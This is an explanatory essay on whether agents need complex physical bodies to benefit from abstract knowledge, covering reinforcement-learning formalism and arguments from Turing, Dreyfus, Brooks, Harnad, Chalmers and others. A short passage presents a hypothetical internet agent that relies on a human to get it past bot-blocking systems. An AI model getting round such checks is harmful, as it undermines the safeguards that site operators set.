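# Does an agent need a complex physical body to use high-level abstractions?

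## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Embodiment, in philosophy, cognitive science and artificial intelligence (AI), is the idea that thinking depends on having a body that senses and acts. People have long disagreed about how much it does, and part of the dispute concerns abstract knowledge, meaning general facts and descriptions that leave out the details of any one situation. According to one argument, abstract knowledge is useful only to an agent whose body can do many different things. On this view, a simulated character with a few simple moves gains little from it, while a real robot could gain a great deal.

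Two agents are given the fact that containers hold liquids. One is simulated on a grid and can only step up, down, left or right. The other is a two-armed robot in a kitchen. The robot can use the fact to fetch water in a jug when there is no clean cup, keep a full pan level, or slide a bowl under a leaking tap. The grid agent cannot pour, fill, carry or tip anything. It will take the same steps with or without the fact, so the fact seems useless to it.

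### The argument in numbered form

1. Abstract knowledge is valuable to an agent only through the actions it changes.
2. An agent with few, simple actions has little behaviour for such knowledge to change.
3. Present simulations offer agents only few, simple actions.
4. Therefore an agent needs a real and complex body to profit from abstract knowledge.

This wording is a reconstruction. Writers on AI have put forward pieces of the argument, usually while arguing for some other conclusion. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2004), in *Post-Embodied AI*, came close to premise 3 when he wrote that the simulated worlds of the time lacked the physical world's richness of sensation and action. He also asked whether general intelligence requires robots whose sensors and moving parts approach the human body in diversity and precision. He answered that a body is valuable, largely because it makes a young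 system much easier to teach, but not necessary. A survey, *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), comes close to the conclusion when it predicts that systems with rich means of sensing and moving "will attain extensive intellectual capabilities". That would make a rich body sufficient for intelligence, but it would not show that one is necessary, which the argument requires.

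### The terms

An agent senses its surroundings and acts on them in a loop, so its actions affect what it senses next. Ma and Narayanan (2026) use the word in this sense in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* and point out that an agent need not have a body, because a program that takes in data and sends data out can qualify. The state is the situation at one moment. For the grid agent it may be just the number of a square, while the kitchen robot has to work it out from camera images and the positions of its joints.

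A primitive action is the smallest command an agent can issue, and the action space is the set of all of them. The grid agent's action space has four members. A robot's is far larger. At the lowest level that *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) describes, the commands set the turning force at each joint of an arm or the speed of each wheel. The horizon is the number of primitive actions an agent takes during a task. A robot that sends its motors twenty commands a second and takes three minutes to make tea has a horizon of 3,600.

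A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI behind most experiments on this question, an agent improves its policy by trial and error, guided by a reward, a number that scores each step. The roboticist George Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, gives the standard formal version, a Markov decision process, as

$$M = (S, A, R, T, \gamma)$$

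Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the action space. $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of arriving there. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number up to 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward. The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows $\pi$, which Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, defines as a discounted sum. Written out term by term, it is

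$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots \;\middle|\; s_0 = s \right]$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state, $r_1$ is the reward that follows the first action, $r_2$ the reward that follows the second, and so on. In these terms premise 1 has a fairly exact meaning: a piece of knowledge is worth something to an agent if it leads the agent to a policy with a higher value.

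An abstraction is a description that drops detail irrelevant to a task, such as "the door is open" in place of millions of pixel values. State abstraction treats many detailed situations as one because they call for the same behaviour. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the example of a hiker walking to a bridge, whose next action doesn't depend on the clouds or on whether the bridge is four paces away or five. Konidaris's example is three chessboards that look different but have their pieces in the same position. A player treats them as one state, even though camera images of them would be very different.

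A skill is a reusable course of primitive actions that an agent chooses as one unit, such as "open the cupboard". It is also called an action abstraction or, in one formal framework, an option. An option has three parts: the states in which it can begin, the policy the agent follows while it lasts, and the probability of stopping in each state. Konidaris describes a robot whose cupboard skill can begin only when the robot stands in front of the cupboard with its arms folded away, and ends with the cupboard open. Skills don't shorten the horizon, because the agent must still issue every motor command, but they greatly reduce the number of choices. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) explains that this is why a planner for a long task, such as preparing a meal, works over abstract descriptions and leaves the motor commands to a lower level.

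Grounding is whatever connects a symbol or an internal state to the things it is about. The symbol grounding problem, a central issue in the philosophy of embodiment, is the question of how symbols get that connection. Ring ties the connection to action. For him, "My keys are in my pocket" amounts to a prediction that if I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel the keys.

Writers use "embodied" in incompatible ways. A physical body has sensors and motors in the real world and is subject to its physics. A virtual body has simulated sensors and limbs in a simulated world. A disembodied system, such as a language model that reads and writes text, has neither. *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) reserves "embodied" for agents with a physical body, and Ma and Narayanan likewise require a presence in the physical world. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*,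 extend the word to simulated systems that sense and act on their surroundings. They hypothesise that general intelligence requires embodiment, and a simulated animal could meet that requirement under their definition but not under the narrower one.

### Where each premise can be challenged

The idea behind premise 1 has a precedent in the pragmatist philosopher William James, who, as Ring reports, held that all useful distinctions must have practical consequences. Ring also lists usefulness to the agent as a property knowledge ought to have. But the word "actions" in the premise is ambiguous. If answering a question counts as an action, then a system that only writes text already acts, and the premise supplies no reason to give it a body. If only moving limbs counts, the premise is false of much human knowledge, since a chef with a broken leg can run a kitchen from a chair by talking. An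 abstraction can also be useful without changing the agent's final policy, if it lets the agent reach that policy after far fewer attempts.

The argument depends mostly on Premise 2, but the number of actions alone doesn't determine the amount of possible behaviour, which also depends on the horizon. Twenty steps with four choices at each allow $4^{20}$ sequences, about 1.1 trillion, although on an open, empty grid they all end on just 441 squares. How much the sequences differ in their results depends on what the squares contain. The robot in the opening example has a richer body than the grid agent, but its world also contains water, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the body. Suppose a pipe bursts on the grid, and a closed ring of low walls surrounds the leak. With the same four actions, an agent that knows such a ring holds water can take the short way past it and stay dry,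 while an agent without that knowledge may go the long way round.

"Simple" is ambiguous too, because a command can be simple to issue but have elaborate effects. For example, one word from a planner can set off a grasping routine in a robot arm. *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark for agents with physical goals, makes the related point that the action interface determines which decisions an agent makes. If "open the cupboard" is a single command, the agent doesn't have to decide how to grip the handle, but it still has to decide whether to open the cupboard. Counting commands is therefore a poor way to judge how much the agent could do with general knowledge.

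Premise 3 is a claim about technology, and it is now out of date. *PAGI World*, a two-dimensional simulated environment from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, includes friction, sticky objects and flowing water, so an agent there could directly use the fact about containers. *Rearrangement* (2020) describes a range of virtual bodies. The simplest moves about and picks things up with something like a mouse pointer. A more complex one moves a simulated arm, and the most complex must grip each object, with the simulator computing the contact forces. A weaker premise, that even good simulations fall short of a real kitchen, still has some support. *Embodied AI Agents* notes that the consequences of high-level actions are hard to simulate, and those are the actions where abstract knowledge should help most.

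The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. Even if all present simulations were as poor as premise 3 claims, a better simulation or a different kind of environment might be enough. In an interview, *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011), Goertzel complained about the limits of both robots and virtual worlds and mentioned the internet, with its billions of documents and millions of webcams, as another place for an AI to operate. The conclusion also requires a body that is both physical and complex, though a body can easily be one without the other. A robot vacuum cleaner is physical but has few actions, while a simulated human figure with dozens of joints has many actions but no physical existence. A complex body also has drawbacks, since, as Konidaris argues, many tasks become feasible for it only with the right abstraction.

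### Four claims about bodies

Discussions of embodiment often confuse four claims that each need different evidence. Acquiring an abstraction means coming to have it, while exploiting one means doing better at tasks because of it.

| Claim | What an agent needs | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | A body, in order to come to have abstractions | What disembodied systems learn; what people know who have lacked a sense or the use of their limbs from birth |
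| Exploitation | A body, in order to do better at tasks because of abstractions | The performance of one disembodied system with an abstraction and without it |
| Complexity | A body with many different actions | Larger and smaller action spaces in the same world, with the same tasks and knowledge |
| Physicality | A body in the real world | A physical robot and a close simulation of it on the same tasks |

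The claims about complexity and physicality can each be about acquiring abstractions or about exploiting them. In the kitchen robot argument, both are about exploiting them, so the robot could have got all its abstractions from a library of text. A language model with a sound grasp of containers would therefore count against the claim about acquisition, but not against this argument. A program that used abstractions to do better at long tasks, while acting only through key presses, would count against the argument directly.

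Much recent writing in favour of bodies is about how agents acquire knowledge and concepts. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) presents knowledge and skills as products of active exploration and physical manipulation rather than passive intake of data. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) draws on the linguist George Lakoff, the philosopher Mark Johnson and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio for the view that a history of living in a body shapes which concepts an agent forms. It leaves open whether an AI without that history lacks part of general intelligence or has a different kind. Neither claim shows that an agent that already has the concepts needs limbs to use them.

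All four are claims of necessity, so one clear counterexample would refute any of them, but even a long run of successful robots cannot prove one. Observing animals in general does not help much either, because there are no bodiless animals for comparison. The choice of tasks also matters. *Towards general embodied intelligence* reports that disembodied AI generalises poorly in changing real-world settings, but a system without motors will fail to wash a cup however much it knows about cups. A fair test of exploitation therefore uses tasks that the agent's own actions could, in principle, complete.

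### Turing's two routes

The choice between giving a machine a body and doing without one is about as old as AI. Turing (1950) ended *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by asking where work on thinking machines should begin. Researchers could start with a very abstract activity, such as chess, or they could give a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teach it English the way people teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which approach was right and thought people should try both.

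Turing had drawn the contrast more sharply in a 1948 report that remained unpublished until 1970. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that Turing imagined a robot with television cameras, microphones and wheels, controlled remotely by an immense computer. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to build a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to see what a "brain" more or less without a body could do, and suggested trying games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

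Turing's 1950 paper already contains some of the later dispute. His child machine would have no legs and might have no eyes. He did not think this mattered much to its education, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, had shown that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. He granted that the orders a limbless machine can obey are bound to be "of a rather intellectual character", which is similar to premise 2. But he thought such a machine would still have important choices to make. The rules of logic permit a very large number of next steps at each stage of a piece of reasoning, and Turing wrote that the choice among them distinguishes a brilliant reasoner from a footling one.

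## Philosophical arguments for and against needing a body

Most AI researchers after Turing took the route he preferred and worked on games, logic and language without giving their programs bodies. Philosophers objected first, then roboticists and psychologists, though not all to the same thing. The Philosopher's *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction* describes defenders of embodiment as united mainly by their enemies, above all Descartes. Few of their arguments lead to the claim that an agent needs many different actions before abstractions are useful to it.

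### Dreyfus on bodily know-how

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus set out his case against such programs in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which Goertzel calls the most impassioned defence of the view that AI needs a body. Dreyfus was interested in skill. In the account he later worked out with his brother Stuart, a learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver hears the engine and changes gear without consulting any rule. The argument has roughly this form:

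1. Intelligent behaviour depends on know-how, including a feel for which of countless facts matter in a situation.
2. People hold this know-how as bodily skill, and nobody can write all of it down as facts and rules.
3. A program without a body has nothing but facts and rules.
4. Therefore a program without a body cannot be intelligent.

Premise 2 has held up well. Goertzel reports that Cyc, a long project to write common sense down in formal logic, had well over a million statements by 2004 and still did not cover what a small child knows. It listed 14 senses of "in" but, in his view, missed the essential one. Premise 3 fitted the programs Dreyfus knew, but it does not fit neural networks, which learn from examples and store the result as numerical weights rather than as rules that someone wrote. A Go-playing network with no body can judge positions in ways its makers cannot spell out.

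The Dreyfus brothers anticipated this reply in a 1988 essay, arguing that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and had a human-like body. Their claim is only about acquiring abstractions, and only human-like ones. It gives no reason to think that an agent that already has the abstractions would need such a body to benefit from them.

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, come closer to a claim about exploiting abstractions. They argue that even abstract planning must respect physical limits, because a system can't plan a feasible route without knowing constraints such as overhead clearance or the load a floor can bear. But this shows only that a planner needs information about a body. A dispatcher can use such information to route lorries around low bridges without having a lorry's body. Tan and Jaiswal also argue that, without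 an agreed test for general intelligence, most researchers will believe in it only when they see a robot cope with the real world for a long time. They may be right about what would persuade people, but that doesn't show what an agent needs. Their definition of embodiment also includes virtual environments, so even a successful argument would not show that an agent needs a physical body.

### Brooks's robots and the Cog project

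Rodney Brooks turned the case for bodies into an engineering programme. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) he proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* counts work on robotics among three landmarks of the early field. Brooks's reasoning, which he developed further in a 1991 paper, bears directly on abstraction:

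1. In conventional AI, programmers decide what to leave out of the description of a problem, and the program then works on what remains.
2. Deciding what to leave out is the hard part of intelligence.
3. A system can do that part for itself only if its own sensors and motors connect it to the world.
4. Therefore an intelligent system needs a physical body.

Brooks built his robots from layers of simple behaviours, each of which connected sensors to motors without a central model of the world. Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing about a kilogram, walked over rough ground and followed people by their body heat. Herbert collected empty drink cans from offices. One behaviour steered it towards table-like shapes, and another lined it up with a can-like shape. The arm started to move when the wheels stopped turning, and the fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them. Herbert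 kept nothing in memory for more than three seconds.

These robots were strong evidence that some useful behaviour needs very little abstract knowledge, but much weaker evidence for premise 3. "Table-like shape" is a state abstraction, since it treats a great many sensor readings as one. Herbert's designers chose it, and so decided what to leave out, just as programmers did in conventional AI. Toto, a later robot from the same laboratory, stored a map of landmarks so that it could return to places it could no longer sense. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh asked in 1991 whether an approach that suited earwigs would scale up to people, and argued that much of what people do requires concepts.

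In 1993, Brooks's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began building Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, arms and torso but no legs. They reasoned that human concepts draw on the human body, so a machine with human-like concepts needs a human-like body. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes the psychologist Rebecca Fincher-Kiefer's summary of the underlying theory, that "the representation of conceptual knowledge is dependent on the body". Cog learned to follow moving objects with its eyes, reach for things and poke them, and it could turn a crank. It never acquired language or anything like a child's general understanding, and the project had ended by 2003.

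Cog's fate does not refute the hypothesis that a body is necessary, since a body could be necessary without being enough. It does count against the hope that a machine will develop abstractions once it has a rich enough body and people to interact with. A year after the project ended, Goertzel complained that robotics research tends to get stuck in engineering and never reaches the cognitive questions. Had Brooks's argument succeeded, it would have established acquisition and physicality. Premise 3 is the doubtful step, because a network trained on photographs that people took also works out for itself which details to ignore.

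### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. The Blog of the APA's *I, Large Language Model* (2025) retells his example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters the learner can't read. The example extends the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating characters he doesn't understand.

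Harnad argued that a purely symbolic system can define its symbols only in terms of other symbols, which never connects them to the things they stand for. He concluded that these symbols have no meaning of their own, and that at least some of them must be connected to things in another way. He suggested that the ability to sort sensory input into categories provides this connection. Not every symbol needs it directly. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" before ever seeing one.

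The zebra example requires only that an agent learn some basic categories through a sense, after which it can learn others through language. A system with one camera and no limbs could meet this requirement. The argument would therefore establish at most part of the claim about acquisition, namely that an agent needs sensors to acquire high-level abstractions. It would not show that the agent needs a full body or that the body must be complex.

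Researchers also disagree about whether text alone is a closed dictionary. In Ma and Narayanan's account, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller hold that no system can get real-world meaning by manipulating text, while Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière hold that text-only models can derive meanings that reach beyond language. One argument for the second view is that people write in response to the world, so the patterns in their writing carry traces of it. A library contains far more of these traces than a dictionary does. Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025), in *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?*, accept that Harnad's problem applies to text-only models but see models that link words to images and robot movements as a possible way out.

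A defender of embodiment can answer that the people who wrote the text language models learn from had bodies. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* argues that fluent language models do not discredit a graded claim about embodiment, since they learn from vast collections of human writing, while a child's language emerges through its own experience. That seems right, but it changes the claim. Abstractions may need a body somewhere in their history even if the agent that uses them does not need one. Vincent Müller, in *20 Years After The Embodied Mind*, observed that defenders of computational theories of mind had made a similar adjustment. They kept their theories but moved to positions that were easier to defend, for example that thinking is symbol processing and a body supplies the grounding.

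### Babies and internal states

Smith and Gasser, in *The Development of Embodied Cognition*, describe the embodiment hypothesis as the idea that intelligence emerges from an agent's interaction with its environment through sensing and moving. They argue that babies become flexible and inventive by starting in a physical, social and linguistic world, so a machine meant to develop these abilities should start there too. If the inference held, it would show that a machine needs such a start to acquire them. But the way one kind of creature acquires an ability doesn't show that there is no other way. *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (2021) includes the more cautious view that a body is "absolutely central" for some organisms in some environments and less so for others.

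Needing a body to develop an ability is also different from needing one to use it. At a workshop recorded in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa discussed people who remain mentally active while drugs paralyse their muscles. A commenter added that people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, have written entire books by blinking. Their past lives with working bodies explain how they acquired their abilities, but not how they use them now. Aizawa agreed, and complained that radical embodiment theorists often confuse thinking with its causes. The philosopher Lisa Miracchi replied that factors outside the brain might still help determine what a person's thoughts are about. That would defend a theory of meaning, but people with locked-in syndrome would still have written their books using only a simple movement.

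The most prominent recent argument for needing a body focuses on internal states such as hunger and temperature more than on limbs. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Neuron* in April 2026), Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues discuss models that take in images or sound as well as text. They distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the surroundings, from internal embodiment, which is a lasting model of the agent's own state. In animals, internal embodiment includes sensing the inside of the body and homeostasis, the process that keeps variables such as blood sugar within narrow limits. They argue that human understanding depends on both kinds, that current models have almost no internal embodiment, and that models therefore need it to generalise and cooperate as people do.

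Their most vivid evidence is a picture of about a dozen dots placed at the joints of a human figure. People immediately see a person, but Google's Gemini 2.0 identified the dots as a constellation. Other versions of Gemini recognised the upright figure, but none of the models tested recognised it when it was rotated by 20 degrees. The models tested in October 2025 included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The authors attribute human skill at this task to people's expertise in moving their own bodies. Yet Gemini improved on the upright figure without having a body, and the authors themselves expect more training and better architectures to deal with such failures.

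Their proposed remedy also requires less of a body than the word "embodiment" suggests. One of their tests would give a model simulated energy and temperature levels, which are numbers in a program, and see whether it rests or looks for food when these fall, even at the expense of its assigned task. They accept virtual environments as a place for learning, and McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*, reports that they see no need to copy human neurobiology. Their argument would thus establish a need for internal variables and feedback. It would support the claim that an agent needs a body to acquire high-level abstractions only if a simulated body counts as a body, and it does not support the claim that the body must be complex or physical.

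*What General Intelligence Requires* goes further and treats physical limits and metabolic cost as part of what intelligence is. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is one example of a very long and difficult goal in a changing environment. All known intelligent agents are organisms, but it doesn't follow that only the goals of organisms can require intelligence.

### Sloman on what acting cannot teach

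The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman has argued that the emphasis on embodiment held up progress. He grants that a robot that acts in the world must, by definition, have a body. But he objects that people add false premises to this truism, such as that intelligence requires one particular type of body, or that all thinking is about sensing and moving. He also thinks that working with physical robots forces researchers to solve too many problems at once.

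In *Comments on "The Emulating Interview... with Rick Grush"*, Sloman (2011) uses two meshed gear wheels to argue that reasoning about what is possible or necessary differs from acting and observing the result. A toddler who plays with the wheels may discover that they always turn in opposite directions. An older person can work out that they *must*, because the teeth are rigid, can't pass through one another and are always in contact somewhere. The older person can therefore explain the regularity and knows when it would fail, for instance if the teeth were made of soft rubber. Sloman concludes that theories built around acting and observing leave out an important part of intelligence. He adds that planners often need to break a continuous world into discrete pieces, because searching through many-step plans is otherwise unmanageable.

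If Sloman is right, an agent can benefit from an abstraction without moving anything, which counts against the claim about exploitation. Someone who thinks a body is necessary can reply that the older person was once a toddler, and that nobody would think of rigidity without having pushed on things. Sloman leaves room for this reply, since he accepts that handling the real machine works better when the knowledge is empirical, because experiments on imagined machines are unreliable. The reply is also only about acquiring abstractions, not using them. The charge that embodiment research held up the field is a judgement about where to direct effort, and it could be correct even if bodies turned out to be necessary.

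### Choosing movements and choosing words

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, deny that choosing a movement differs in principle from choosing a word. They consider two things a body might add:

1. A body allows different actions, such as turning a wheel. But this is true of every tool, and shows only that robots suit jobs that involve movement.
2. A body lets a machine influence what data it receives. But a program without a body could learn the same causes and effects from a large enough set of relevant observations, so the advantage is one of efficiency.
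3. Therefore movement through space has no special power to produce intelligence.

Premise 2 needs more care, because observations alone, however many, can fail to reveal what causes what. Falling barometer readings precede storms, and a program that only reads weather records might find them equally consistent with the idea that barometers cause storms. To rule that out, someone has to move the needle by hand and see that no storm follows. The program doesn't need a hand to learn this, because it can read a report of the experiment or run one of its own in whatever medium it can affect. If premise 2 is amended to include such experiments, the argument counts against the need for a physical body and against the idea that limb movements are a privileged kind of action.

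Beaulieu and Kriegman accept embodiment but want a stricter notion of it, on which a system is embodied only if it takes part in building and maintaining itself and can change what it senses and does. A phone isn't harmed when its battery runs out, because it works just as well after someone charges it the next day. Present robots don't meet the stricter standard, and a program that can't move through space might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot. Beaulieu and Kriegman offer this notion as a route to more flexible machines, and it does not imply that an ordinary program gets no benefit from abstractions.

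### Chalmers and Goertzel on partial dependence

The question whether thought needs the senses is much older than AI. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), by the philosopher David Chalmers, traces it through Aristotle, Aquinas and Hume. Aristotle said that the soul never thinks without an image. In March 2023, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a debate on language models in which Yann LeCun, Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning argued that sensory grounding is necessary, and Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan argued that it is not.

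Chalmers disputes the argument that language models do not genuinely think because they lack senses and genuine thought requires senses. He questions whether they lack senses, since text input is arguably a kind of sense and some models also have cameras. He puts more weight on rejecting the claim that thought requires senses. He argues that a being with no senses, which he calls a pure thinker, could in principle think about itself, logic, mathematics, and hypotheses about an outside world, though it could not fully understand redness or how to ride a bicycle. He claims only that the argument fails to show that language models don't think, and does not claim to have shown that they do.

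The natural objection is that a pure thinker's mathematics would be empty marks, like the words in Harnad's dictionary, which are defined only by other words. But the concept of a successor, the next number after a given one, seems to depend far more on its place in a structure than on any sensation. If so, the claim about acquisition fails for some abstractions and may hold for others, and the abstractions that depend least on the senses are among the most abstract people have.

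Goertzel, approaching the question from engineering, took a middle position. He recommended what he called impure embodiment, in which a system has a body, real or simulated, but also learns from conversation and prepared text. He argued from the sentence "Ben gave Izabela the ball." A system can learn from a written rule that Izabela now has the ball. It is harder to write a rule for whether Ben still has what he gave, because he may still have a cold after giving it to Izabela. A programmer can add a rule for solid objects, then exceptions to that rule, and so on without end, but a system that watches many acts of giving could learn the pattern.

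His argument treats a body as an aid to learning, and is reasonable as such, but it has proved too pessimistic about text. In 2004 he thought that extracting common sense from ordinary writing required a good grasp of language, which itself required common sense. Language models acquired both together by predicting enormous amounts of text, although how far their knowledge of the physical world extends is a question for experiments.

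### Ma and Narayanan's argument from four properties

Ma and Narayanan give the most systematic argument that a body is unnecessary. A body, for them, has to be physical, but the things that ground a symbol's meaning may be digital. They then argue:

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causality and the ability to learn from experience.
2. An agent without a body can have each of these, given at most grounding and interaction.
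3. Therefore intelligence does not require a body.

Motivation requires the agent to rank some situations above others. A system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, so its values must come from outside, whether from hunger or from human ratings of its answers. Some argue that prediction does not need grounding, since language models predict human text extremely well from its statistics. Causality needs interaction, because an agent learns what its actions cause by acting and seeing what changes. The environment must follow consistent rules, but it need not be physical. For example, a program can find out which edit caused a failure by changing a line of code and rerunning the tests.

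An agent that learns from experience needs a way to value situations and a way to reach better ones. As examples, they cite programs that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by trial and error, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The game programs are enough to support their point, but AlphaFold is a poor example of learning by trial and error because it learned mainly from structures that biologists had already determined.

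The argument is valid, so the main question is whether premise 1 is true. Ma and Narayanan collected five established definitions of intelligence and argued that an agent with the four properties would satisfy each of them. But the properties come in degrees. A small program that learns noughts and crosses has a goal, anticipates replies, discovers which moves lead to wins and improves with practice. Hardly anyone would call it intelligent, though it has all four properties. It also fails the first of the five definitions, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which requires success in a wide range of environments. Premise 1 must therefore mean that an agent is intelligent if it has *enough* of each property. Someone who thinks intelligence requires a body can then reply that only an embodied agent will ever have enough. Showing that each property is possible without a body doesn't answer this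 objection.

Their argument about physical intuition has a related problem. They say an agent in a digital environment doesn't need it, because intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, a narrower definition than Legg and Hutter's, which refers to a wide range of environments. They add that a system could in theory learn physical intuition from images and sound, but concede that this would be extremely inefficient and that a body may be the only practical way. Another of their five definitions, by François Chollet, equates intelligence with how efficiently an agent turns experience into new skills. By that definition, an agent is less intelligent to the extent that it learns about the physical world inefficiently.

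They imagine, for example, a language model that works on the internet and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It looks for websites that buy code fixes or data processing, writes small programs to sell, compares the returns and shifts its effort to whatever pays best. A cooperative human transfers money, passes identity checks and gets it past systems that block bots, but contributes no ideas. The agent does borrow a body for these few tasks, but it directs that body through written requests, and its choice of what to sell depends on general knowledge about markets and customers. If such an agent does better because of that knowledge, the second premise of the numbered argument for a complex body is false. However, the example is imaginary, and they assume that the agent could match the human on arbitrarily complex tasks.

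They also concede that AI will probably arise *first* from embodiment, because it is so hard to simulate a rich and consistent environment. This reason is weaker than it seems, since their own example uses the internet, which already exists and doesn't need to be simulated. AI development has also gone the other way so far. The most general systems of 2026 grew out of models trained on text, images and code, and many robots now rely on such models for knowledge. The concession is more plausible for physical intuition, where it amounts to saying that having a body is the easiest way to learn some abstractions.

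### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

Someone could accept everything Ma and Narayanan say about bodies and still think that learning from human text is not enough. *Shared worlds, shared minds* objects that generative models learn passively and can't choose what to attend to or direct their own learning. This objection fits early language models better than recent ones, which also learn by trial and error on tasks such as programming. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that human data can carry a system only about as far as human knowledge already goes. To discover something new, they said, the system must act and observe the consequences. Its rewards must depend on those consequences, such as an exam result or a change in heart rate, rather than on a rater's opinion of whether an action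 looks sensible.

This argument also covers agents without robotic bodies. Silver and Sutton list robotic arms as one channel among several, including ordinary computer interfaces and remotely operated telescopes. Their main illustration is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated around a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. Its actions were steps in a proof, and its experience was what the checker returned.

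If acquiring new abstractions takes interaction, a body can provide it, but so can a proof checker. Mathematics is a favourable case because checking a proof takes little computation and the checker is never wrong. To learn how a new drug affects patients, or whether a sauce will thicken, an agent needs someone or something to carry out a physical test, and it has to wait for the result. The agent doesn't need its own body for this, since a laboratory can run the test on instructions sent by e-mail.

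## What abstraction saves in planning and learning

Most philosophical arguments about bodies concern how an agent acquires abstractions. The value of an abstraction to an agent that already has it can be measured partly in mathematical terms, by how much computation or trial and error it saves the agent in finding a good policy. If the argument for complex bodies is right, this saving should be large for a robot and negligible for an agent with a few simple moves.

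### Konidaris's dilemma

According to Konidaris, a general-purpose agent needs rich senses and a versatile body to handle many kinds of task. But that richness makes each task harder, and often too hard to solve, unless the agent finds a simple description that leaves out most of the detail. He models the agent's whole life as one very large Markov decision process, in which the body fixes the states and actions and only the reward changes from task to task. For each task, the agent has to build and solve a much smaller decision process.

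Konidaris's main example is chess. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess in about four hours by playing against itself, but its designers had given it a simplified description of the game. The board was an 8-by-8 array in which each square was empty or held one of six types of piece in one of two colours, and the actions were legal moves, such as the pawn on e2 to e4. A robot at a chessboard gets high-resolution colour images and can only drive the motors in its joints. It has to cope with the camera angle, the lighting, the style of the pieces and its own type of gripper, none of which has anything to do with chess. Konidaris concludes that such a robot can feasibly learn the game only by building something like the description AlphaZero received.

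This resembles the argument for complex bodies but runs in the other direction. If he is right, a complex body creates a need for abstraction, but an agent without one may still have a use for it. If AlphaZero received photographs of the board instead of the array, it would have to learn to recognise positions before it could learn to play well. The array therefore saves it a lot of work, even though the legal moves it chooses from are the same in both cases.

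Neural networks have learned to play many Atari video games straight from the pixels, without being given a simplified description, but Konidaris thinks they probably build one themselves. Their choice of action depends only on the last of many layers, so training tends to make the earlier layers turn the image into a more useful representation.

### Skills as options

An agent can shrink its set of states with state abstraction and change its set of actions with skills. The standard formal account of skills is *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which extends the notion of an action to include options. An option $o = (I_o, \pi_o, \beta_o)$ consists of the states where it can start, its policy, and its probability of stopping in each state. For "leave the room", $I_o$ contains every position in the room, $\pi_o$ leads to the door, and $\beta_o$ is 1 in the doorway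 and 0 everywhere else.

To plan with an option, an agent needs to know how much reward to expect while it runs and where it is likely to end. The option can then stand beside the primitive actions in an ordinary planning method such as value iteration, which Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, write as

$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_{o \in A \cup O} \left[ R_\gamma(s,o) + \sum_{s'} T_\gamma(s,o,s')\, V_i(s') \right]$$

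Here $A$ is the set of primitive actions and $O$ is the set of options. The planner keeps a table with an estimated value $V_i(s)$ for every state. On each sweep through the table, it calculates a total for every action or option in each state and stores the highest. The total is the reward $R_\gamma$ along the way plus the estimated value of the states the action or option may lead to, which $T_\gamma$ weights by their probability and discounts for the time taken. With primitive actions alone, information about a distant reward travels back one step per sweep, but an option that lasts ten steps can carry it back ten steps in one sweep.

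### A grid and an arm in numbers

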